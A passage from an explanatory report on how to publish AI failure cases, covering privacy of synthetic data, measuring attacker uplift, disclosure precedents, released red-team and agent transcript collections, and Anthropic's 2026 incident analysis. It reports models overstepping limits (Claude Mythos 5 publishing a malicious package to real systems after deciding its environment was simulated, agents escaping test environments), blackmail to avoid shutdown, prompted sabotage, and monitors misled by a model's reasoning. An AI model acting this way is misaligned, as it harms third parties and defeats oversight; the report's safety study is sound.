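Sun and colleagues chose unusual records because these are likely to be the easiest to detect. They made 100 versions of the private data, each with a 50% chance of containing one of the chosen records, and generated synthetic text from every version. They then trained a simple word-prediction program on each synthetic collection and measured the probability it assigned to the record. They compared this with the probabilities from programs trained on other data from the same source. If the probability was unusually high, the record had probably been in the private data.

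The test detected some influence from individual records even with tight privacy budgets. Differential privacy allows this, since it limits a record's influence without removing it, but some results exceeded the limit that ε should have set. Sun and colleagues suggest that the generators may already have been trained on some of the "private" text. That explanation is doubtful, because the guarantee should hold whatever text the model was trained on before. Chance also decided which records were in the private data, so earlier exposure should have affected included and excluded records equally. A software error or random variation might explain these results better.

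If a laboratory trains its main model on users' conversations and later uses the same model to generate synthetic failure cases, the model could repeat details from those conversations. The privacy bound ε for the synthetic cases would not cover details learned in the earlier training.

### Matching averages, different contents

Synthetic conversations can look realistic on average while getting most of the details wrong. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, generated 240 conversations about mental health. They took profiles from a US health survey and had one model play each person while another played a supportive chatbot. A psychotherapist helped design the role-play. They compared the synthetic conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions.

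A model checked both sets for evidence of 21 personal attributes, such as age, occupation and history of counselling. It found an average of 9.03 attributes per synthetic conversation and 9.11 per real one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But 17 of the 21 attributes appeared at significantly different rates in the two sets. The table shows some of the largest gaps.

| Attribute | Synthetic conversations that revealed it | Real conversations that revealed it |
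|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Level of distress | 95.8% | 48.1% |
| Severity of depression | 85.8% | 27.4% |
| Age | 47.1% | 87.7% |
| Sex | 25.4% | 85.8% |
| Education | 27.9% | 59.9% |
| Pregnancy | 0% | 28.3% |

Seven attributes appeared too often in the synthetic conversations, which added 2.13 attributes to the average conversation. Ten appeared too rarely, which removed 2.29. Because these errors almost cancelled out, a holder that checked only the average number of attributes per conversation would have concluded that the synthetic conversations were an excellent match.

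Wang and colleagues think the role-play instructions probably made the model concentrate on symptoms, while real people often reveal their age or sex in passing. The instructions also told the model to treat personal information as private. Some of the difference may instead be because the real sessions were with human counsellors, and people may talk differently to a chatbot.

If a hospital tested its redaction software on the synthetic conversations, these errors could make the software appear safer than it is. Age and sex, two of the facts that identified Governor Weld, would be much rarer in the test than in real conversations.

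Synthetic failure cases could go wrong in the same way. A collection might have the right average number of tool calls but contain too many dramatic leaks and too few subtle errors, such as an altered dose. The holder should compare the share of each type of failure with its share in the real cases. It should also compare how often particular causes and effects occur together, because a collection could have the right shares of planted instructions and leaks but match causes with the wrong effects.

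### Testing whether a released case is still useful

General similarity measures can't show whether readers can learn the same lesson from a released failure case as from the original. The holder could test this more directly by asking reviewers to diagnose the failure, building a monitor from the released cases, and trying to reproduce the failure.

For the diagnosis, one group of reviewers would read the original transcripts and another would read the released versions. Each reviewer would choose a cause from the same list, which should include "cannot tell" so that nobody has to guess. Suppose two people who read the original agree on the cause in 80% of cases. If someone who reads the released version agrees with a reader of the original in 78% of cases, little has been lost. If they agree in only 50%, the released version is probably missing important evidence. Agreement among readers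 of the released version isn't enough, because they may all be misled in the same way.

None of the experiments in this section included such a test. Chen and colleagues came closest by having a model answer questions from the released data, but those questions were about whole collections. Li and colleagues' measure of what survives redaction in Anthropic's interviews doesn't cover the cause of a failure either.

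To test a monitor, the holder would build one version from the released cases and another from the originals, then try both on real failures that neither was built from. It should set both to wrongly flag the same share of good runs, such as 5%, and compare how many failures each catches. Sun and colleagues did much the same with classifiers for medical, legal and financial documents, but not with records of AI failures. METR's tests of monitors don't show how well one built from its cases would catch natural failures, because METR had told some of the agents to misbehave.

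The holder should report these results for each type of failure, though there will often be few cases of each. If a monitor catches eight of ten real cases of altered doses, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Ten cases would be enough to reject a monitor that catches none of them, but not to choose between two fairly good ones.

The third test applies to a sanitized transcript or an artificial scenario that someone can run again. The hospital would give the assistant the original form and the altered form many times each, and compare how often it emails the file. If the assistant emailed the file in 60 of 100 runs with the original and 55 of 100 with the altered form, the true difference could be anything from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 9. To measure the difference to within about 5 points, the hospital would need roughly 750 runs of each form.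 It would also need the same version of the assistant, which the vendor may have replaced by then.

Anthropic has re-run its own models from edited transcripts to find out why they failed, not to check a redacted version before release. The method could also be used for that check. For example, the hospital could learn whether replacing the ferry pilot's illness with diabetes makes the assistant less likely to obey the instruction.

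A good result on this test can also be a reason not to publish, because if the assistant obeys the altered form as often as the original, it still contains a working attack. The hospital could instead publish the failure rate and describe the instruction without quoting it, but outside engineers could not then repeat the test.

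## Measuring whether a published case still helps an attacker

How much harm a published attack does depends on what its readers could have done without it. Residual hazard counts only that difference, so a publisher could in principle measure it by comparing two groups of people. Both groups attempt the same attack on a test system with the same public material, but only one also receives the sanitized case. Then

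residual hazard = severity × (success rate with the case − success rate without it)

If 30% of people succeed with the case and 10% succeed without it, and each successful attack exposes forty patients, the case adds an average of eight exposed patients per attempt. The publisher could also compare how long the attack takes or how much it costs, because a case that cuts the work from a month to an afternoon is dangerous even if both groups eventually succeed. Severity is partly a matter of judgement, because no calculation shows how many leaked appointments are as bad as one altered dose.

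### No standard measure

The closest research concerns "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using an AI model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the increase in someone's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. They found that AI companies promise to track it but use different tasks and scoring, so nobody can compare their results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because it does not specify the study design, the quantity measured or the direction of the effect.

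Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the success rate with AI by the rate without it. This ratio is easy to compare across studies, but it can mislead a publisher because it doesn't show how many more attacks succeed. An increase from 1% to 2% doubles the success rate but adds one successful attack per hundred attempts, while an increase from 40% to 60% has a ratio of only 1.5 but adds twenty. If attacks succeed only with AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model makes a new kind of harm possible.

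In a test of whether a published case still helps an attacker, the comparison group also needs access to today's public AI models, because real attackers have them. Uplift studies usually withhold AI from that group to measure what the AI adds.

Nobody appears to have run such a trial on a redacted document. Researchers who publish risky findings generally argue that the benefits outweigh the risk, but they don't measure the risk. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which examines how people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite, argues that its measurements should help defenders more than manipulators because companies already sell this kind of manipulation. The researchers still withheld their templates for generating content. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), about a training method that can reinforce a model's bad behaviour, judges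 that the value to defenders "substantially outweighs" the advantage to attackers. Both judgements are plausible, but readers can't check them.

### A trial with two groups

A biology experiment is a good model for a trial of residual hazard. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

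Several features of Hong and colleagues' design would suit a trial of a failure case. They registered their main measure of success before the work began, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Firewalls blocked the internet group from using AI tools, and the researchers recorded partial progress as well as final success.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

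Partial progress was more informative, with the AI group ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence of what current models add. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Many participants made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. METR (2026), one of whose staff helped run the trial, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running.

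Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The participants answered difficult biology problems and did no laboratory work. Attacks on AI systems also mostly take place on a computer, so the laboratory result offers little reassurance to a publisher of failure cases.

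A trial of the hospital's case would be far cheaper than either. Biology researchers have to use safer stand-ins for the harmful task, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that success on a stand-in may not predict success on the task itself. The hospital could let people attack a copy of its actual assistant, loaded with invented patient records, and finish in a day.

Suppose it gives forty people the sanitized case and forty only public material. Six of the first group succeed and four of the second, or 15% and 10%. The difference is 5 percentage points. Its standard error is

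√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 40 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.074

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or roughly −9 to +19 points. The hospital could truthfully report "no significant difference", but with forty patients per attack, a 19-point increase would expose almost eight more patients each time. A null result from a small trial therefore does not show that a case is safe.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead. The publisher decides in advance the largest increase it would tolerate, and calls the case safe only if the whole interval lies below that limit. If the case makes no difference and 10% of people succeed without it, the hospital would need about 50 people in each group for a 90% chance of ruling out a 20-point increase, and about 760 in each group to rule out a 5-point increase. Measuring the time taken or the number of steps completed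 could reduce these numbers, because even participants who fail would provide useful data.

The choice of limit matters more than the statistics. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher. In the hospital's trial, that would mean half the readers succeeding instead of a tenth. A trial designed to detect an increase that large could be small, but it would probably miss a doubling.

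The hospital should recruit participants who are skilled enough to use the published case but could not have found the attack themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication helps such people most. A trial might find no hazard if its participants were complete beginners, who couldn't use the case, or top security researchers, who didn't need it. The hospital should also vet its recruits, since the trial teaches half of them an attack.

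### Expert scores and automated tests

Few publishers could run a trial for every case, so most will ask experts to score the hazard. Drawing on Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the experts would estimate how likely attackers are to have the knowledge already, how much skill and further work they would need to use it, and whether defenders have a fix they can distribute quickly.

Experts can badly misjudge what people will manage to do. In a forecasting study linked to Hong and colleagues' trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were at least 5 points too high, and the trial did not find the predicted 15-point gap. Experts could as easily underestimate the danger when a step removed from a published case turns out to be trivial. Vaccaro and colleagues also cite wide disagreement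 among biosecurity specialists about the risk from AI.

Anyone who has read the original transcript will find it hard to judge what a stranger could do with the redacted one, so the scorers should see only the sanitized case. They should also consider what the gaps reveal. *Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025) urges companies to publish their analyses of how someone might attack their products, but warns that leaving out a real threat with no defence gives attackers a good hint. A redaction can give a similar hint if everything around it is intact. Rewriting a whole passage in less detail may be safer than deleting one line from it.

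An automated test replaces the human participants with an AI model. The publisher runs the model many times against a test copy of the assistant, with and without giving it the sanitized case, and compares the success rates. Hundreds of runs may cost less than paying one participant, so the test can detect small differences and the publisher can repeat it whenever a new model comes out.

The result applies only to that model, that version of the assistant and the instructions the model received. A low success rate may mean that the model refused to try, or that it deliberately did badly, which Vaccaro and colleagues list among the weaknesses of standard safety tests. People and models may also benefit from different parts of a case. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often beat the novices using them, so testing only people could underestimate an attacker who delegates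 the work to a model.

Automated tests are therefore better at showing that a case helps an attacker than at showing that it doesn't. If the model succeeds far more often with the case than without it, the publisher has good reason to cut more from it. If not, a trial with people may still be worthwhile if an attack could do serious harm.

### How the hazard changes after publication

A measurement of how much a published case still helps an attacker is out of date as soon as the defences or the public models change. Fixing a product lowers the risk from the case, at least for that product.

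Better public models can make a published case more or less dangerous. A model that cannot find an attack by itself may still be able to work out the steps that the publisher removed. A still better model may find the attack without the published case, which then adds little. The following invented figures show how this could happen.

| Stage | Success with public material only | Success with the sanitized case | Difference |
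|---|---|---|---|
| At publication | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| A new public model can fill in the removed steps | 4% | 45% | 41 points |
| A later model can find the attack unaided | 70% | 72% | 2 points |
| The vendor repairs the assistant | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The third stage is the most dangerous for patients, even though its residual hazard is low. By then the publisher's decision makes almost no difference, and only a repair will help.

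Biology offers a real example of the second stage. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that AI agents can increasingly do design work with specialised biological software on their own, which lets a wider range of people use it. If a publisher had left out such a step because it needed an expert, the omission would now give less protection.

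Nobody can withdraw a published case, so the publisher has to consider the worst point in this sequence as well as the first. A laboratory could run the automated test with a stronger model it has not yet released, to see what the public may be able to do some months later. If the results differ greatly from those with public models, the laboratory could delay publication until the repair is in place.

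### What happened with software flaws

Security researchers have debated for decades whether to publish software flaws, and they have data on both attacks and repairs. Full disclosure does seem to help attackers. In comparisons of real attacks with limited disclosure as the baseline, publishing everything at once made a first attack more likely and made attacks spread faster.

Releasing a fix can also attract attackers. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that patched flaws drew more attacks on average than either secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. After allowing for time since publication, they found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks, while patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks that gradually faded. Patches probably attract attacks because they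 reveal where the flaw was and many users are slow to install them.

Using data on software flaws from 2001 to 2003, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang estimated that public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Their statistical model separated the effect of disclosure from other influences, such as how serious a flaw was. Without that adjustment, the data can mislead. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plots them, and vendors appear to have fixed the flaws that only they knew about sooner than the public ones. This is because people tended to report the most serious flaws privately, and vendors fix those first.

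Disclosure therefore seems to speed up both attackers and vendors. The usual compromise is to warn the vendor privately and publish later. This compromise works well for software because, as Shevlane and Dafoe explain, vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it.

Disclosing software vulnerabilities often helps defenders more than attackers, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the same is true of publishing AI research. Some flaws are hard to fix once they are published. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly thinking of misuse such as mass-produced fake text, where no single vendor can protect the victims.

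Some parts of a failure case are easier to fix than others. The hospital's vendor can stop the assistant from emailing strangers, and if it runs the assistant on its own servers, every customer gets the fix at once. Attackers who learn of the flaw from the fix will then have nothing to attack. But the underlying weakness, that the model treats text in a document as an instruction, may be much harder to remove, and other products may share it. Delaying publication of that part by a month or two may achieve nothing.

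### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, US government advisers tried to have two scientific papers published with details redacted and access to those details restricted. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for flu in people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team had done similar work, and the two teams had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. The board had no legal power to stop publication.

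In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes the second half of the plan, which would have given authorised researchers the full papers.

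The experts disagreed about how severe the harm might be. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human H5N1 infections, 340 of them fatal. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that the virologist Peter Palese thought this 59% death rate was too high because it left out people with mild or no symptoms. Others replied that blood tests of exposed people supported a rate between 30% and 80%.

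They also disagreed about how much the papers added. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that all the mutations already existed in natural strains, though not together in one strain. This supported publishing, since nature might produce the combination anyway and health officials would need to recognise it, but it equally supported redaction, because the papers showed which mutations to combine.

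Twenty-two scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication after a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012. The board then examined revised papers with more information about how the viruses spread, decided the work was less dangerous than it had seemed, and reversed its advice. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* followed in June.

The board also had a practical reason. Ken Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that it could not make redaction work because there was no good international way to send the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. Redaction would therefore have kept the details from health officials in the countries where the virus was spreading. A laboratory that plans to publish a sanitized case and show the full transcript to vetted readers should set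 up those readers' access first.

### The arguments for openness and restraint

Supporters of openness point out that attackers share what they know while defenders often work alone. If one hospital's assistant obeys planted instructions, a hundred others may have the same weakness, and the publisher can't warn them privately because it doesn't know who they are. Skilled attackers will find the weakness sooner or later, so withholding the case mainly keeps it from small organisations with no researchers of their own. It also lets the vendor postpone an expensive repair.

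Supporters of openness argue that partial secrecy often fails. When OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. Supporters also distrust the publisher's judgement of what is dangerous, since a company can describe almost anything embarrassing as a hazard.

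The argument for restraint is that a publisher can release more details later but can't take back what it has already released. An attacker needs only one unrepaired system, so defenders have to find and repair all of them. When the worst outcome is very severe, even a small increase in its likelihood can outweigh the benefit of teaching many engineers a useful lesson.

Advocates of restraint also answer the claim that someone else will publish anyway by pointing out that if every researcher reasons like this, the dangerous material comes out even when nearly all of them would prefer that it didn't. Shevlane and Dafoe propose that researchers ignore what other publishers might do and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Under this proposal, researchers still consider the chance that attackers will discover the knowledge themselves.

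Publishers can avoid much of the disagreement by describing the weakness without releasing the exact attack. Another hospital can check whether its own assistant follows instructions in uploaded forms without seeing the wording that worked. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* takes this approach, publishing measurements and withholding templates. The decision is harder when engineers need the exact wording to test a repair. The argument for publishing it is then strongest if a repair exists and many organisations have to install it, and weakest if no repair is known, because publication would help attackers immediately but help defenders only if it led somebody to find one.

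### Effects on later models

A transcript that doesn't help an attacker may still spoil a safety test once later models have trained on it, and residual hazard does not cover this contamination.

Rewording the transcript doesn't reliably prevent this. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) warns that paraphrases and closely related examples can also make a model's test results less trustworthy, and that the usual checks for matching strings of words miss them. A hospital that describes the ferry pilot as a retired teacher protects her privacy, but a model trained on the altered case may still recognise a test built on the same plot. Developers can keep some scenarios private, as METR did with part of its collection, or stop using a test once they have published its transcripts.

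It is less certain whether models learn to misbehave from accounts of misbehaviour. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding stories of misaligned AI to the training text had a small effect, but the ordinary text mattered more. When they filtered out most discussion of AI before training, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31% on one set of questions and from 40% to 22% on another. The filter removed about 9% of the main training text, including science fiction and general discussion of AI, so the result does not show what published failure cases contribute. Adding stories about well-behaved AI worked better than filtering, reducing the two rates to 9% and 6%.

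Anthropic found a similar pattern in a well-known failure of its Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The company's public statement, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful explanation. Safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when a model had to use tools, it probably fell back on what earlier training text had led it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story.

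The evidence for this is indirect. Kutasov and colleagues added documents about how Claude should behave and stories about admirable AI, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They did not retrain a model without the stories about evil AI. The models in these experiments had finished their main training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that publication can't have caused the behaviour.

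The limited amount of text in a set of published cases is only partly reassuring. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on stories totalling 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) significantly reduced misbehaviour. Five hundred long transcripts could easily contain as much text. But the researchers used the stories in a separate stage of training, while transcripts collected from the web would be mixed with hundreds of billions of other tokens. A developer that deliberately trained a model on failure cases at a late stage would have more reason to worry.

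Developers can screen their training data, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that text can pass an automated screen and still make a small model misaligned. Publishers can help developers by marking each case as a record of a failure, keeping the explanation attached to the transcript, and including a canary string.

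## What laboratories and researchers have published and withheld

AI developers and researchers have been publishing records of failures for several years, some as complete transcripts and some as a few paragraphs of prose. The early releases were large collections of conversations. In 2026, after AI agents attacked real computers in several incidents, developers also had to decide how much to publish about individual incidents.

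### Red-team attacks and public chats

In 2022 Anthropic released 38,961 conversations in which paid crowdworkers had tried to get its models to produce harmful text, a practice called red teaming. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) say they published the attacks so that others could analyse and learn from them. The workers had written these conversations for red teaming, so the release did not expose ordinary users. Anthropic replaced each worker's identity with an arbitrary number, which lets researchers study how one person's attacks develop but also lets a reader collect everything that person wrote.

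Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) used only the opening messages from Anthropic's data, with newly generated replies, to train Llama Guard, a model that screens conversations for unsafe content. A list of attacks would have been enough for that work, but someone studying why a model complied after several refusals would need the whole conversation. The attacks targeted models from 2022, so they are probably of little use against current ones.

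The public chat collections contain conversations that people had for their own reasons. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share what they wrote. They ran software to remove personal details and replaced each IP address with a code. Like the crowdworkers' numbers, the code lets a reader group conversations that probably came from the same person. They also published each user's country and state.

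LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues released in 2023, contains a million conversations with 25 models. Its publishers kept the unsafe conversations, including jailbreak attempts, for safety research. They used the collection to train a content filter that performed about as well as GPT-4, and used the jailbreaks to build a safety test. Anyone who downloads the data must accept terms that forbid passing it on and allow the publishers to demand its deletion. This resembles licensed access, but with much lighter vetting than a statistical office would apply.

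Researchers later found private information in WildChat that the software had missed. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) reports that personal details often turned up in unexpected contexts, including 48% of requests for translation and 16% of requests to edit code. It also reports conversations about sexual preferences and drug use, which a program that searches for names and phone numbers does not catch. *Breaking News* (Brigham, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that journalists who had agreed to share their conversations had pasted in confidential correspondence with sources who had not agreed to share it.

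About five months after the million-conversation version of WildChat came out, its publishers removed the conversations that the *Breaking News* team had flagged. They could not remove those conversations from copies already downloaded.

### METR's edited transcripts

MALT, a collection of agent transcripts METR released in October 2025, has fewer privacy problems because the agents worked on test tasks. METR withheld about a third of the transcripts, partly to avoid contaminating its tests and partly to reserve some that nobody had used to train or tune a monitor. Researchers who need the full set can request it by email.

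The public part also covers only 30 families of related tasks instead of 86, so a monitor that does well on the public transcripts may do worse on the others. An outsider would have to ask METR to find out.

METR also changed the transcripts it released. To get examples of deliberate underperformance, it had instructed an agent to sabotage its work. The agent often mentioned this instruction in its chain of thought, so a monitor could have detected the sabotage by looking for those mentions. METR therefore had another model edit the reasoning, so that "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". It put every chain of thought through the same process, including those from agents that had received no such instruction, so that a monitor could not identify sabotage by signs of editing.

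These edits make the transcripts better for testing monitors but worse for studying motives, because an agent that was following orders now appears to have chosen sabotage. METR avoids misleading readers by explaining the change and printing examples. It also reviewed about a hundred transcripts and found no incorrect edits. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because with no errors in a random sample of 100, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or roughly 130 of the 4,426 transcripts that include reasoning.

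METR also made versions of the same data in which the chain of thought was shorter, vaguer or in a mixture of languages. In one, an agent's careful discussion of whether to hand over a password became a few broken phrases about "email stuff". The monitors did about as well on these versions as on the originals. So publishing a paraphrased chain of thought may be good enough for building or testing a monitor, at least when the misconduct is obvious, as METR says it is in many of its prompted examples.

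METR searched its existing runs for natural examples and found 103 in which an agent had tried to bypass the rules of its task without being prompted to, but no natural cases of sabotage. All 1,505 prompted runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because Anthropic let customers see that model's raw reasoning. Outside researchers may therefore choose which models to study based partly on what companies let them see.

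### The Mythos 5 transcript

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find information hidden on a simulated network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. In the case that later worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

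In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic promised a "lightly redacted transcript" of the Mythos 5 case within a week. It said it could not yet release the other transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript on 9 September with *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a much longer analysis that also disclosed a fourth incident. By then the company knew of seven runs that had attacked real systems, and it published the transcript of one.

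Privacy is a plausible reason for withholding at least some of the rest. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of a real company's users and retrieved their chat histories. The tool results would contain personal data about people who, like the forty patients in the hospital's transcript, had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems in the Mythos 5 case belonged to security companies, which install new packages to examine them. That may have made the transcript easier to clear for release, though it must still have needed care because one system leaked its owner's credentials.

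Attack material was probably a smaller obstacle, because an attacker would learn little from a thousand pages of well-known methods. Anthropic said in July that the models had used basic techniques and had not found or exploited any complex flaws.

Neither of Anthropic's two posts lists what the company removed from the transcript. In the September analysis, the quotations from Mythos 5 still mention PyPI by name, but one quotation from another model has a bracketed label in place of a service's name. A list of the changes would have been useful because the main dispute about this case is whether Mythos 5 had good reason to think its surroundings were simulated. The evidence consists of details such as domain names and security certificates, which a publisher is likely to cut.

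### How the diagnosis changed

The July report already contained some evidence against the company's first explanation. According to the report, Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic still concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's conduct doesn't match what its developers intend. The models had arguably been reasonable to believe the prompt.

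By September, Anthropic thought instead that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless. Anthropic had re-run the model from edited transcripts, read its chain of thought more closely and analysed its internal activity. The table shows some of the tests and what an outsider would need to repeat them.

| Test | Result | Needed to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
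| Show each tool result on its own to a fresh copy of the model | The copy judged 79% of the results to be from real systems; during the incident, the reasoning said so about 1% of the time | The tool results and the model |
| Add evidence that the internet is real just before the model commits to its plan | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%; the share of runs that went ahead stayed at about 45% | The exact text up to that point and the model |
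| Add a line saying outright that the server is on the public internet | No run uploaded the package by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated way to do it | The exact text and the model |
| Ask whether anyone outside might be harmed, and call the question private | Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% | The exact text and the model |
| Look for unspoken doubt in the model's internal activity | Signs that the environment was real in 19% of the actions where the reasoning called it simulated | The model's internal workings |

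The second test is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it thought the targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it stop more often. That evidence changed what the model wrote, but the model still acted the same way. The third test partly supports the July explanation. The model gave up its original route once the text said explicitly that the targets were real, so its view of the situation did affect its behaviour.

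Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, almost none did. A reader who saw only an excerpt from around that point could easily have concluded that the model had never suspected it might be affecting real systems.

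These results are less certain than the percentages may make them seem. Anthropic relied heavily on other AI models to grade the answers, and its staff could not check every grade. Its edits may also have produced situations that would not arise in a real run. It considers the evidence from the model's internal activity inconclusive by itself, and says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

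That uncertainty is a good reason to publish the transcript. A reader can look for passages that Anthropic overlooked or misread, and anyone with access to the model can try different edits.

In the third incident in the July report, an internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic thought this might mean that more advanced models respond better, though it said it would need more tests. When Anthropic later re-ran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The original outcome now looked like luck, though the model might have stopped later in some of the other runs.

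In that test, the rate at which the model stopped fell from 5.5% to zero when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one or made other identifying details look fake. The drop is small, but the reason for it is clear enough. The company's name was the detail that most needed protection, and it was also the evidence that should have made the model stop. If a publisher sanitizes a transcript with an obviously invented name, the model's decision to continue will look more reasonable than it was, and a re-run may give a different result. A realistic substitute would be better, along with a note that the original name belonged to a real company.

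Transcripts can also serve as tests for other models. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and newer models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where the model committed to its plan, and let each take the next turn. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of these re-runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. Other developers can now run the same test on their own models. The results need caution because a model that continues from another model's actions may not behave as it would have from the start. The test will also become less useful if later models train on the transcript.

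### When the reasoning misleads a monitor

Anthropic gave the incident transcripts to one of its monitors, an AI model instructed to look for misconduct, followed by a second filter. The company designed the monitor mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also to detect unusually reckless actions. The monitor caught far more of Mythos 5's actions when it saw only the user's messages, tool calls and tool results than when it also saw the chain of thought, because it treated Mythos 5's claims that the targets were simulated as true.

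The internal research model's transcript suggests that monitors should see a model's reasoning. The monitor flagged the incident only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. It flagged none of the tool calls or tool results, perhaps because they did not show by themselves that anyone had been harmed. Without the reasoning, the monitor would probably have missed the attack completely.

A publisher therefore can't assume that the chain of thought is either essential or dispensable. If the transcript separates the reasoning from the actions, readers can test a monitor with and without the reasoning. They can't yet do this for the internal research model's attack because Anthropic has not released that transcript.

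### Incidents described in prose

Other developers and testers have relied on written reports. In September 2026, OpenAI published six incident reports and a framework for disclosing incidents. It had disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Only outside investigators could read the transcripts of that attack at length. Written reports are quicker to produce and much safer for the people and companies involved, but readers have to rely on the company's diagnosis, as they did with Anthropic's in July.

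A written report can also show how often failures occur, which a single transcript can't. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents it was testing had acted outside their instructions on the real internet. In one run, an agent had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. The institute then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Because it also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, readers can calculate the failure rate, which they can't do from the Mythos 5 transcript alone.

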